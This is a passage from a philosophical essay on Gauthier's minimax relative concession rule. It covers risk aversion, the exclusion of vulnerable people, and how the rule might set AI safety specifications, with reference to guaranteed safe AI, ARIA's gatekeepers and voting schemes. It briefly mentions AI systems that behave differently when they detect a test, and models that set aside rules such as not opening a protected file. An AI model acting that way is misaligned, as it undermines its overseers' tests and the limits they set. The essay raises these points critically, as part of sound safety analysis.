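Paul can get the smaller share just because he is poorer, even if he is no more timid than Rosa by nature. Suppose each has a utility equal to the square root of their total wealth, but Rosa starts with $10,000 and Paul with nothing. Rosa's utility is then almost a straight line over the next $100, and the rule again gives Paul almost exactly $38.

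Suppose that Paul needs $20 for a course of medicine, has no use for more, and benefits in proportion to how much of the course he can buy. The rule gives him $16.67. This leaves him a sixth short of the full course and Rosa a sixth short of the full $100, so their relative concessions are equal. The Nash solution would give him the whole $20.

Paul would also get $16.67 if he wanted the $20 for cinema tickets. If the medicine would save his life, we might try to represent this by multiplying all his utilities by a million, but the million would cancel out when we calculate his relative benefit. Scale invariance therefore removes the information about need that an arbitrator would most want.

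The same insensitivity can protect a weak party. Suppose $100 is available to treat two patients, and each dollar buys ten times as much relief for Sam as for Dora. Maximizing total relief would give Sam all the money. The rule gives them $50 each, because getting more relief from each dollar doesn't entitle Sam to a larger share. Chen and Hooker see a drawback in this kind of result, since a party who needs a lot of resources for a small gain can hold the total far below what is possible. Dora's advocate might instead complain that she gets only a tenth as much relief as Sam, and that equal relief would require spending about $91 on her.

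### Why fear of no agreement is costly

Paul's loss illustrates a general result. In 1981 the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that a party's greater risk aversion helps its opponent under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, provided the agreements themselves involve no risk. Their theorem also covers Gauthier's rule, which matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there are two parties.

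Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, give an easy-to-follow proof that a more risk-averse party gets less money under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They scale each party's utility so that no deal is worth 0 and the whole sum is worth 1. If someone more risk-averse replaces one party, the newcomer's utility is higher at every amount between nothing and the whole sum. At the old agreement, the newcomer therefore has a larger relative benefit than the opponent, and money has to move to the opponent to make the two equal again.

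The effect grows with the degree of risk aversion:

| Paul's utility from y dollars | Certain sum he values as much as an even chance of $100 | Paul's share under the rule | Paul's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| √y | $25 | $38.20 | $33.33 |
| Fourth root of y | $6.25 | $27.55 | $20 |

Rausser and Simon argue that the result is also fragile. For any bargainer, they can find another who gets better terms against every opponent despite being more averse to every risk except those involving a breakdown or an agreement almost as bad. Fear of the worst outcomes weakens a bargainer, while caution about choices among good outcomes may do no harm. This does little to help Paul, because a poor person has the most reason to fear leaving with nothing.

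Risk aversion can help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than no agreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a risk-averse party then needs better terms to make the risk worth taking. They prove this for the Nash solution, but Gauthier's rule can behave the same way.

Suppose Paul has $100 in savings and Rosa proposes a venture that succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, they divide $100. If it fails, Paul loses $36, and no contract can shift that loss to Rosa. If Paul cares only about his average return, he needs at least $36 from a success, and both solutions give him $68. If his utility is the square root of his wealth, he needs at least $44, and both solutions give him about $71.40.

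This exception could help people negotiating over dangerous work or risky loans, but only if they can safely refuse. Someone who will go hungry without a deal has little to lose from a bad one, so the exception gives the least help to those in the weakest position.

### People with nothing to offer

However small Paul's share, Rosa needs his consent to get anything. Others have no such hold over the people around them. Critics of justice as mutual advantage argue as follows:

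1. According to the theory, just rules are those from which every self-interested party gains relative to no agreement.
2. Self-interested people will share the benefits of cooperation only with those who bring them a net gain or could do them harm.
3. Some people, and most animals, can neither bring others a net gain nor threaten them.
4. The theory therefore gives them no claim to a share.
5. But at least some of them have claims of justice.
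6. The theory is therefore wrong about what justice is.

The objection holds even if no one is completely helpless. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes people whose contributions increase everyone else's share from people whose inclusion reduces it. Someone who can produce $10 but needs $30 to live on is in the second group.

Suppose Ann and Ben can make $100 together and Cleo can add nothing. Because Gauthier limits each person's claim to the surplus they help create, Cleo's ideal payoff equals her baseline, and the formula for her relative concession divides by zero. She is therefore excluded from the bargain rather than given an unfairly small share in it.

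Gauthier accepted much of this. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) quotes Gauthier's remark that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He was not much troubled that readers might find this wrong. In another passage, quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022), he asks what weight such intuitions can have if morality is to fit within rational choice.

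David Hume reached a similar conclusion in the eighteenth century. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas this way, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. The stronger party decides who counts as powerless, and its judgment can be mistaken or dishonest.

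Future generations are a harder case because they cannot do anything for people who are already dead. Gauthier includes them by arguing, in a passage quoted in *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999), that generations overlap, so each person cooperates with some who are older and some who are younger. This forms a chain of indirect cooperation that runs through history. If we squander resources, for example, we have less to offer the young people whose help we will need in old age, and they will have less to offer their own successors.

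The chain of agreements between generations is weaker when harm is delayed. If we bury waste that will begin to leak in 300 years, nobody we deal with will suffer from it, and neither will the people they deal with. Each generation can offer the next the same terms as before until the leak begins, so nobody along the chain has a self-interested reason to object.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), argues that contract theories also neglect the people who care for dependents. Suppose Alan and Carol could each make $40 alone or $100 together, so the rule gives them $50 each. If Carol has to look after a disabled child, she could make only $20 alone, and the two could make $80 together. The surplus is still $20. Alan still gets $50, but Carol now gets $30 and has to support two people with it.

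Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), extends the criticism to the treatment of animals and poor countries. She argues that contract theories confuse who chooses the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. A theory could require bargainers to protect the interests of a child who cannot bargain. But Gauthier cannot simply add this requirement, because he would have to show why self-interested bargainers should accept it.

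### Barry's contrast with impartiality

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry separates the idea that justice consists of limits on self-interest that benefit everyone from the idea that justice is a form of impartiality. He thinks philosophers have often mixed the two together.

Nielsen (1994) explains in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality* that an agreement for mutual advantage has to reflect bargaining power, since anyone whose share was small compared with their power would have a reason to upset it, while an impartial agreement is one that people would reach if they could not turn bargaining power into advantage. Paul can object to his $38 by the impartial standard, because he gets less than half only as a result of being poorer and having more to fear from a breakdown.

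Nielsen concludes that theories of mutual advantage do not explain what justice is, though they may give self-interested people a reason to act justly. He points out that someone facing starvation may rationally accept a subsistence wage, or even slavery. Gauthier's rule is less harsh than this suggests. If Rosa could make one final offer, Paul would accept a few cents, but under the rule he gets $38. Nielsen's criticism is stronger against the exclusion of people like Cleo, who never get to bargain.

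Barry later added an argument about motives. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, reports that Barry asks three things of any theory: what makes rules just, why people would follow them, and whether that motive supports those rules. Barry thinks mutual advantage fails because people who agreed to the rules out of self-interest will break them whenever they can do so unnoticed. Gauthier replies that people benefit from seeming trustworthy, and that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. This gives people a reason to be honest only with those whose cooperation they may need.

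Barry's own theory also uses a contract. His parties know their talents and circumstances, as Gauthier's do, but they also want principles that nobody with the same aim could reasonably reject. Critics whom Cross discusses complain that "reasonably" leaves too much undecided and that the theory relies on a prior belief in human equality. Barry accepts that it relies on this belief. He can therefore include Cleo from the beginning, but he has no argument for a sceptic who denies that she is an equal.

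### Whether the excluded contribute after all

According to several replies, fewer people are excluded than the critics suppose. Many disabled people already contribute, and others could if society removed the obstacles. If a $30 ramp lets someone produce an extra $50, everyone can gain from building it. Eriksson grants this but notes that self-interested people will not build the ramp if it costs $70.

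The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that self-interested people would agree to support those who are disabled as a form of insurance, since anyone can become disabled. This works for future accidents but less well for people disabled from birth. Gauthier's contractors know their own circumstances, so the healthy ones have no reason to pay the same premium as someone who already needs care.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others can contribute by trusting them, because widespread trust makes agreements cheaper to enforce, which benefits everyone. Eriksson doubts that this benefit would always cover the cost of care, and adds that disabled people are no more uniformly trusting than anyone else. She also worries about counting love as a contribution, because a carer has dangerous power over someone whose food depends on making the carer feel loved.

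Contractors could also protect those they care about. In an example from the philosopher Andrew Cohen, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. The dog gains protection without contributing anything. But this would not protect a stray that no contractor cares about. Gauthier's contractors also take no interest in one another's welfare, so he would have to change his account of them to use this reply.

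### Vanderschraaf's providers and recipients

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, questions the assumption that only contributors can have a claim. He argues that rules can benefit every contributor and also people who contribute nothing, and supports this with a repeated game, which Eriksson describes in detail.

In each round, a provider produces a good and meets a recipient. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer and destroy the good, while an inactive recipient can only take what the provider gives. People move between these roles at random. Under Vanderschraaf's proposed rule, a provider gives half to anyone who has kept to the rule and nothing to anyone who has broken it. Active recipients reject all offers from rule-breakers. A provider who refuses to share with an inactive recipient therefore does worse in later rounds.

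People accept sharing with the inactive because they expect to be helpless themselves at times. Someone might be inactive for a fraction p of the rounds and otherwise be a provider who meets only inactive recipients. If she has Paul's square-root utility, half the good is worth about 0.71 of the whole to her, so sharing gives her 0.71 in every round. Without sharing she averages 1 − p, so sharing is better for her when p is above about 0.29, the threshold Eriksson reports for this case.

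Eriksson objects that the contributors would do better to share with people who are temporarily inactive and leave out those who will never contribute. If nine people produce $90 and a tenth can never produce anything, an equal split gives each person $9 with the tenth included, while the nine could have $10 each without the tenth. Punishment can keep the inclusive rule in place once it exists, but it could do the same for almost any rule, so self-interested people would still need a reason to set up that one. They would have one if they could not tell who was permanently inactive, but with severe disabilities they usually can.

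Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics tend to conflate: that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers only the first. Van Schoelandt concedes that there is no guarantee and suggests that critics may be asking too much of a theory of justice. The likelihood of protection depends on the society, and he leaves that question for further research.

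Vanderschraaf thinks the greater danger is that the theory could include too many beings. Without a contribution requirement, a society might extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. But if mutual advantage is compatible with including or excluding almost anyone, it does not determine whom a just society should include.

### Justice as one part of morality

Sugden accepts that the vulnerable have no claim based on mutual advantage but denies that this leaves them without protection. In Hume's theory, justice covers property, its transfer by consent, and promises. Duties of humanity, such as caring for one's children and helping the destitute, come from sympathy and can be as strict as those of justice. Eighteenth-century British law required parishes to support the poor out of local taxes.

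The two kinds of duty can also grow together. Sugden describes British workers who, before the welfare state, took up collections for colleagues who were sick. Each gave because he might need help himself. Once people follow the rule that everyone who is well should contribute, it is a small step to the rule that everyone who is well should contribute if they can. Sugden suggests that people may take this step because they tend to extend a general rule beyond the cases it arose from, or because they think it inhumane to shut out colleagues who cannot contribute. Either way, when the others follow the wider rule, each worker has a self-interested reason to follow it too, because those who don't will lose their own right to be helped.

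Rawls likewise warned against expecting an account of justice to cover all of right and wrong, and Wolff (1996) asks whether we should want one theory to win the contest Barry set up. Moehler's theory also gives bargaining a limited role, reserving it for severe conflicts between people who don't share a morality.

This reply would seriously undermine Gauthier's aim of giving moral reasons to people who have no sympathy for others, because duties of humanity would not move them. He would also have to say whether those duties come before the duties set by the bargain. If Cleo's care costs $20 and Ann and Ben must pay for it before they divide their $100, each of them ends up with $40. If they divide the money first, each has a claim to $50, and Cleo's care depends on whether they are humane enough to give some of it up.

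## Using the rule to set AI safety specifications

An AI developer may not need anything from the people it puts at risk, just as Ann and Ben don't need Cleo. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach, called guaranteed safe AI, that lets us ask precisely how much risk those people should have to bear. The paper argues that tests alone cannot establish that a powerful system is safe, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. It calls for developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead.

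The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system will run a chemical plant next to a town, and the specification limits the probability of a toxic leak to 1 in 10,000 a year. If the verifier proves that the probability is at most 1 in 20,000, the system passes, but the same proof would not be enough if the limit were 1 in 100,000. The plant's owner and its neighbours may well want different limits. A verifier can check the system against any of them, but the proof gives no reason to choose one over another.

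Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which they say people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. They also rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. But humans want incompatible things, so even at level 7 someone would have to decide how to settle their conflicts.

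### ARIA's call for bargaining solutions

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has supported this approach through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. Its original goal was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems against a world model and a specification. In October 2024, the call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for work on how society should govern such systems.

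One open problem in ARIA's call was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences are irreconcilable. ARIA suggested combining different requirements about what a system should reach and avoid into a single score for each course of action. It also suggested using machine learning to explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find the one that a bargaining solution selects. Gauthier's rule or the Nash solution could serve as that bargaining solution, and ARIA did not favour either. The call also mentioned social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It cited *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that this field is well placed to deal with conflicting human input to AI systems.

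Of the six projects ARIA funded, the closest to bargaining is "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", led by the computer scientist Markus Brill. His team wants to combine people's conflicting views about acceptable risk into specifications that a gatekeeper could use. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from this project, studies which options a society should consent to, given each person's attitude to each option. Its methods use approval thresholds and minority vetoes, and can accept several options or none, so they are not bargaining solutions.

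ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI systems to use its mathematical tools. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that it was better to improve the tools themselves. The cancellation makes it less likely that anyone will soon test a bargaining solution on a working gatekeeper. ARIA now concentrates on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. By April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and become a technical adviser. The original call also announced a £1 million second phase to evaluate the effects on society, with applications expected to open around late 2026.

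### A specification as a bargain

To apply Gauthier's rule to the chemical plant, we can treat the developer as one party and the exposed bystanders as the other. The feasible outcomes are their payoffs from specifications a system could meet. The developer claims its payoff under the loosest specification that leaves the bystanders no worse off than without an agreement. The bystanders claim their payoff under the strictest specification that leaves the developer no worse off.

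Suppose the developer's payoff, x, can be as high as 100, and the bystanders' payoff, y, can be as high as 10, perhaps from jobs and cleaner production. Each unit the bystanders gain reduces the developer's payoff by 10, so the frontier is y = 10 − 0.1x. If the developer may not deploy the system without an agreement, the baseline is (0, 0). The rule then gives (50, 5), and each party concedes half of its claim.

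Now suppose the developer can deploy without an agreement, which would give it 60 and leave the bystanders at −20. The developer still claims 100, because no specification can give it more. The bystanders can claim only 4, the most they can get if the developer receives at least 60. If both parties get a share b of their possible gain, their payoffs are

x = 60 + 40b and y = −20 + 24b.

These payoffs lie on the frontier when b is 6/7, which gives about (94.3, 0.6).

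| Baseline (developer, bystanders) | Gauthier's rule | Each party's relative concession under the rule | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (50, 5) | 50% | (50, 5) |
| (60, −20) | (94.3, 0.6) | 14.3% | (100, 0) |
| (60, −1,000) | (99.8, 0.02) | 0.4% | (100, 0) |

As when Ann threatened Ben, the bystanders get less even though their relative concession is smaller. The developer's terms improve further if deployment without an agreement would be more dangerous. The Nash solution gives the bystanders nothing in both cases.

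Gauthier's proviso would rule out the second and third baselines. At the rate in this example, the developer would have to give up 200 to fully compensate for a loss of 20, so it would not deploy without an agreement and the baseline would return to (0, 0). But like the master who profits from coercion, the developer has no self-interested reason to accept the proviso.

A similar problem can arise between companies if each treats its rivals' risks as part of the baseline, because every new deployment can then seem to add little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a clause in one company's safety framework that ties its risk tolerance to the risks other companies accept. It argues that a company should set its tolerance in advance and derive its safeguards from that.

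### People who only bear risk

The bystanders in the example can gain something from the plant, but other people might face only its risks. If the baseline is no deployment, any specification that permits deployment leaves these people worse off, so there is no agreement for the rule to select and they effectively have a veto. Their relative concession is undefined, like Cleo's. A programmer who dropped them from the calculation for that reason would remove all protection from the people with the strongest objection.

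Compensation can make agreement possible. Suppose a system earns its developer $100 and imposes a risk that bystanders would accept for $2. Either side could claim the full $98 surplus, so the rule splits it equally. The developer pays the bystanders $51, which leaves each side $49 better off. But if the developer can deploy without paying, the baseline is $100 for the developer and a $2 loss for the bystanders. The two sides cannot both do better by agreeing, so the bystanders get no compensation.

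It is also unclear whether the town should count as one party or many. Suppose nine neighbours have the same preferences and face the same specification. From a baseline of (0, 0), Gauthier's rule gives (50, 5) whether they bargain together or separately, because only the largest relative concession matters. If they bargain separately, the Nash solution moves to 10 for the developer and 9 for each neighbour. Under Gauthier's rule, the developer therefore has no reason to insist that a town bargain as one party, but a town of 100,000 people has no more influence than a single household.

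Some people at risk cannot take part because they live far away or are not yet born. A trustee could bargain for them but would have to guess their preferences, and self-interested parties would have little reason to appoint one.

### Finding out what the parties want

Gauthier assumes that bargainers know one another's preferences, but a real developer knows much more than the bystanders about what it stands to earn. Suppose it values the loosest specification at 100 but reports 200, and reports its other gains truthfully. If nobody is willing to set a safety limit by lottery, the rule gives the developer about 66.7 and the bystanders about 3.3, instead of 50 and 5. The Nash solution would stay at 50 and 5, because the exaggerated option gives the bystanders nothing. Gauthier's rule is more vulnerable to this kind of lie because it measures every concession from the ideal point.

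Honest parties may also find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but they can work out their relative benefits by comparing gambles. If a party's relative benefit from a specification is b, it is indifferent between that specification and a gamble with probability b of its favourite specification and probability 1 − b of the baseline. At (50, 5), for example, the bystanders would be equally happy with a coin toss between the strictest specification and no deployment. Seven yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, can find b to within one percentage point. But if the baseline involves a disaster, people would have to judge gambles that include that disaster, and their answers may not be reliable.

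*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), by Choo, Goldberg (a member of Brill's team) and Teh, also uses yes-or-no questions, but for a more modest purpose. It looks for a way to deploy an AI system that meets every stakeholder's own minimum standard, or else proves that the available options contain none. A deployment can be a mixture, such as sending 90% of traffic to a high-performance but risky model and 10% to a more robust one.

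In one example, three stakeholders consider three options, each unacceptable to at least one of them, but all three accept a mixture of the options in the proportions 25%, 60% and 15%. To find such a mixture, the algorithm proposes one and asks whether each stakeholder accepts it. If someone refuses, it varies the proportions to find the limits of what that person will accept, where their answers change from no to yes. It then proposes a mixture within all the limits found so far. It stops when everyone accepts or when no mixture can satisfy all the limits. In the second case, the developer has to design a safer option.

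This method does not require anyone to state their utilities, but it does not determine which mixture to use when everyone accepts more than one. Gauthier's rule could determine that, but it would need more information. Yes-or-no answers also still have the baseline problem. Choo and colleagues note that stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system that would otherwise be in use. If bystanders expect the developer to deploy without their consent and leave them at −20, they might accept almost anything better.

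### When the worst outcome is a catastrophe

A specification can benefit bystanders on average and still carry a small chance of disaster. Suppose one is worth 6 to them if all goes well but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident worth −1,000 to them. Its expected value to them is about 5, so the rule could select it with a baseline of (0, 0).

The rule takes into account how bad the bystanders think the accident would be. If they valued the loss at 10,000, the expected value would be about −4 and they would reject the specification. Scale invariance doesn't remove this information, because the information is about how one party compares its own outcomes. But a mistake about probability can matter just as much. If the loss is 1,000 and the real chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the specification is again worth about −4, and the bystanders have agreed to something worse than no deployment.

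Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, the world model should err on the side of overestimating the system's possible effects. This would help with known uncertainties but not with a danger that everyone had overlooked. People can renegotiate many bad agreements once they learn they misjudged the risks, but they cannot do so if a catastrophe has killed them.

### Whether the developer would comply

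When the developer needs an agreement to deploy, the rule has two advantages. Each party expects to gain, and nobody has to decide how much profit is worth a unit of the neighbours' health. A regulator who maximized total utility would have to make that comparison.

The developer would also have some reason to comply, because it would rather have 50 than nothing. But if it can deploy without permission and get 60, it does better by ignoring an agreement that gives it 50. The baseline that protects the bystanders then produces a stable agreement only if the developer expects a penalty worth more than 10 for ignoring it. The agreement at (94.3, 0.6) needs no such penalty because its baseline already reflects the developer's power, but it hardly protects the bystanders.

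A verifier could make enforcement easier. ARIA's call describes a future platform on which many parties could check that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate only with those they can recognize as trustworthy, and a proof they can check is better evidence of trustworthiness than a promise. But the proof would show only that a particular system meets the specification, so the bystanders would still need some way to know that the developer was running that system.

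### Floors, vetoes and votes

A rights floor would set a minimum level of protection that nobody could bargain away. Suppose the law requires every specification to give the bystanders at least 3 and forbids deployment without an agreement. The floor lowers the most the developer can claim from 100 to 70, which moves the outcome from (50, 5) to about (41.2, 5.9), even though (50, 5) already met the requirement.

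If the floor applies only to agreements and the developer can still deploy without one, the baseline is (60, −20) and the rule gives about (69.6, 3.04). The bystanders get almost exactly the legal minimum, so nearly all their protection comes from the floor rather than the rule.

Setting a floor also requires stating it in a form that people can apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that this is not yet possible for the risk that AI will help someone develop biological weapons. It proposes a floor that would take effect if AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a preset threshold, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. Researchers would first need better estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Bargainers would need similar estimates to work out their expected payoffs, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer bargaining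 to a floor.

Another option is to give every affected person a veto. This protects people who only bear risk. But if a plant has thousands of neighbours, any one of them could block it when everyone else wants it, or demand a large payment to allow it. Dong and colleagues instead give groups a veto that depends on their size. In the simplest version, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and agree that enough of the other options are better. If the group makes up a fifth of the voters, its members must all prefer more than four fifths of the options to the one they want to block.

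That version can approve options that most people oppose, so Dong and colleagues also propose a version that compares the number of people who object with the number who approve. If 80 people approve of an option and 20 object, the objectors can block it if they all prefer more than three quarters of the options to it. An option also needs the approval of at least half the voters.

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on five datasets, including rankings of AI-generated answers to ethical questions and a survey about who should receive donated kidneys. Simple majority approval accepted options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of 60 kidney cases. The simpler veto prevented this, but in all 60 kidney cases it accepted at least one option with less than majority approval. The second version avoided both problems in every case. The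 tests did not use formal safety specifications, and the theory assumes that people report their views honestly.

In a vote among 100 people, the developer has one vote and can do little to block a strict specification, but in a bargain, nothing happens without its consent unless the baseline already permits it. Bargaining is therefore better for getting a powerful developer to cooperate, and voting is better for deciding what society should require of it. At present, affected people often have neither kind of influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that many AI systems ignore democratic input completely or provide no way to give it.

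An impartial contractualist such as Scanlon would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a specification. The bystanders could reject (94.3, 0.6) because it reflects the developer's power to harm them, and people with nothing to offer the developer could object too. But a verifier needs an exact limit, and a test of reasonableness may not provide one. Impartial reasoning might therefore be more useful for choosing the baseline and the floors, and a bargaining rule for choosing among the remaining specifications.

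### Experiments with related methods

Researchers have tested several related ideas in machine learning, though not on safety specifications. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026), the closest match to Gauthier's mathematics, considers how one predictive model should serve several groups of people. It treats the reduction in each group's prediction error as that group's gain and chooses the model that maximizes the smallest relative gain. With two groups, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

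In one example, Han and colleagues use age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The possible improvement over a simple average is about ten times larger for non-white workers. A standard method that minimizes the largest absolute shortfall achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but scores −74% for white workers, which means its predictions for them are worse than the simple average. The relative method achieves 57% for both groups. If the simple average is one of the available models, the relative method cannot leave either group worse off than that average, because choosing it would give both groups a score of 0.

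Groups often differ greatly in how much room they have for improvement. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of states, groups and features, and the two groups had roughly similar room for improvement in only 27% of them. But their problem is much easier than setting a safety specification, because the researchers can estimate prediction errors from data and choose the baseline themselves, and the groups do not bargain with or threaten each other.

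*Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) proposes negotiated contracts that set a fairness threshold, a weight for harm and a limit on lost accuracy. In simulations with 20 stakeholders over 150 rounds, a procedure that first narrows the options using the median and then applies Nash bargaining produced a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. The combined procedure reached agreement in every round, whereas requiring unanimity never did. This suggests that giving every stakeholder a veto could be impractical when a specification has many stakeholders. However, total satisfaction can rise even if some people lose, so the higher figure does not show that everyone had reason to accept the contract.

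Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should itself approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach, and spend more effort on this when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. They count an agreement as mutually beneficial if it leaves everyone better off than their best outside option, provided it involves no deception, manipulation or coercion. They measure the benefit with the Nash product, but mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky approach as an alternative.

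Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone affected. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to open a protected file when its owner cannot be reached. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods were somewhat less accurate than those told to negotiate, but their accuracy was still high and they produced less text.

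The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought the parties would agree to. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply this kind of reasoning, but not that its conclusions are right. It also did not require the models to calculate a bargaining solution. The ability to set rules aside could even be a disadvantage in a safety specification, since a guarantee is of little use if the system can ignore it whenever it predicts that everyone would agree to the exception.

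Models have more trouble with Gauthier's own theory. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tested 14 models on 150 moral dilemmas, 30 for each of five ethical theories. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for good reasoning under each theory, and another AI model judged how well the answers met them. The average score was 56.7 out of 100 for Gauthier's contractarianism, compared with 65.9 for Kantian ethics and 64.8 for utilitarianism. Scores for Gauthier's theory ranged from 27.3 to 72.2, so a developer who asked for Gauthier-style reasoning about a specification could have got very different advice depending on which of these models they used. Newer models may score higher, and *MOREBENCH* did not test whether models could calculate minimax relative concession.
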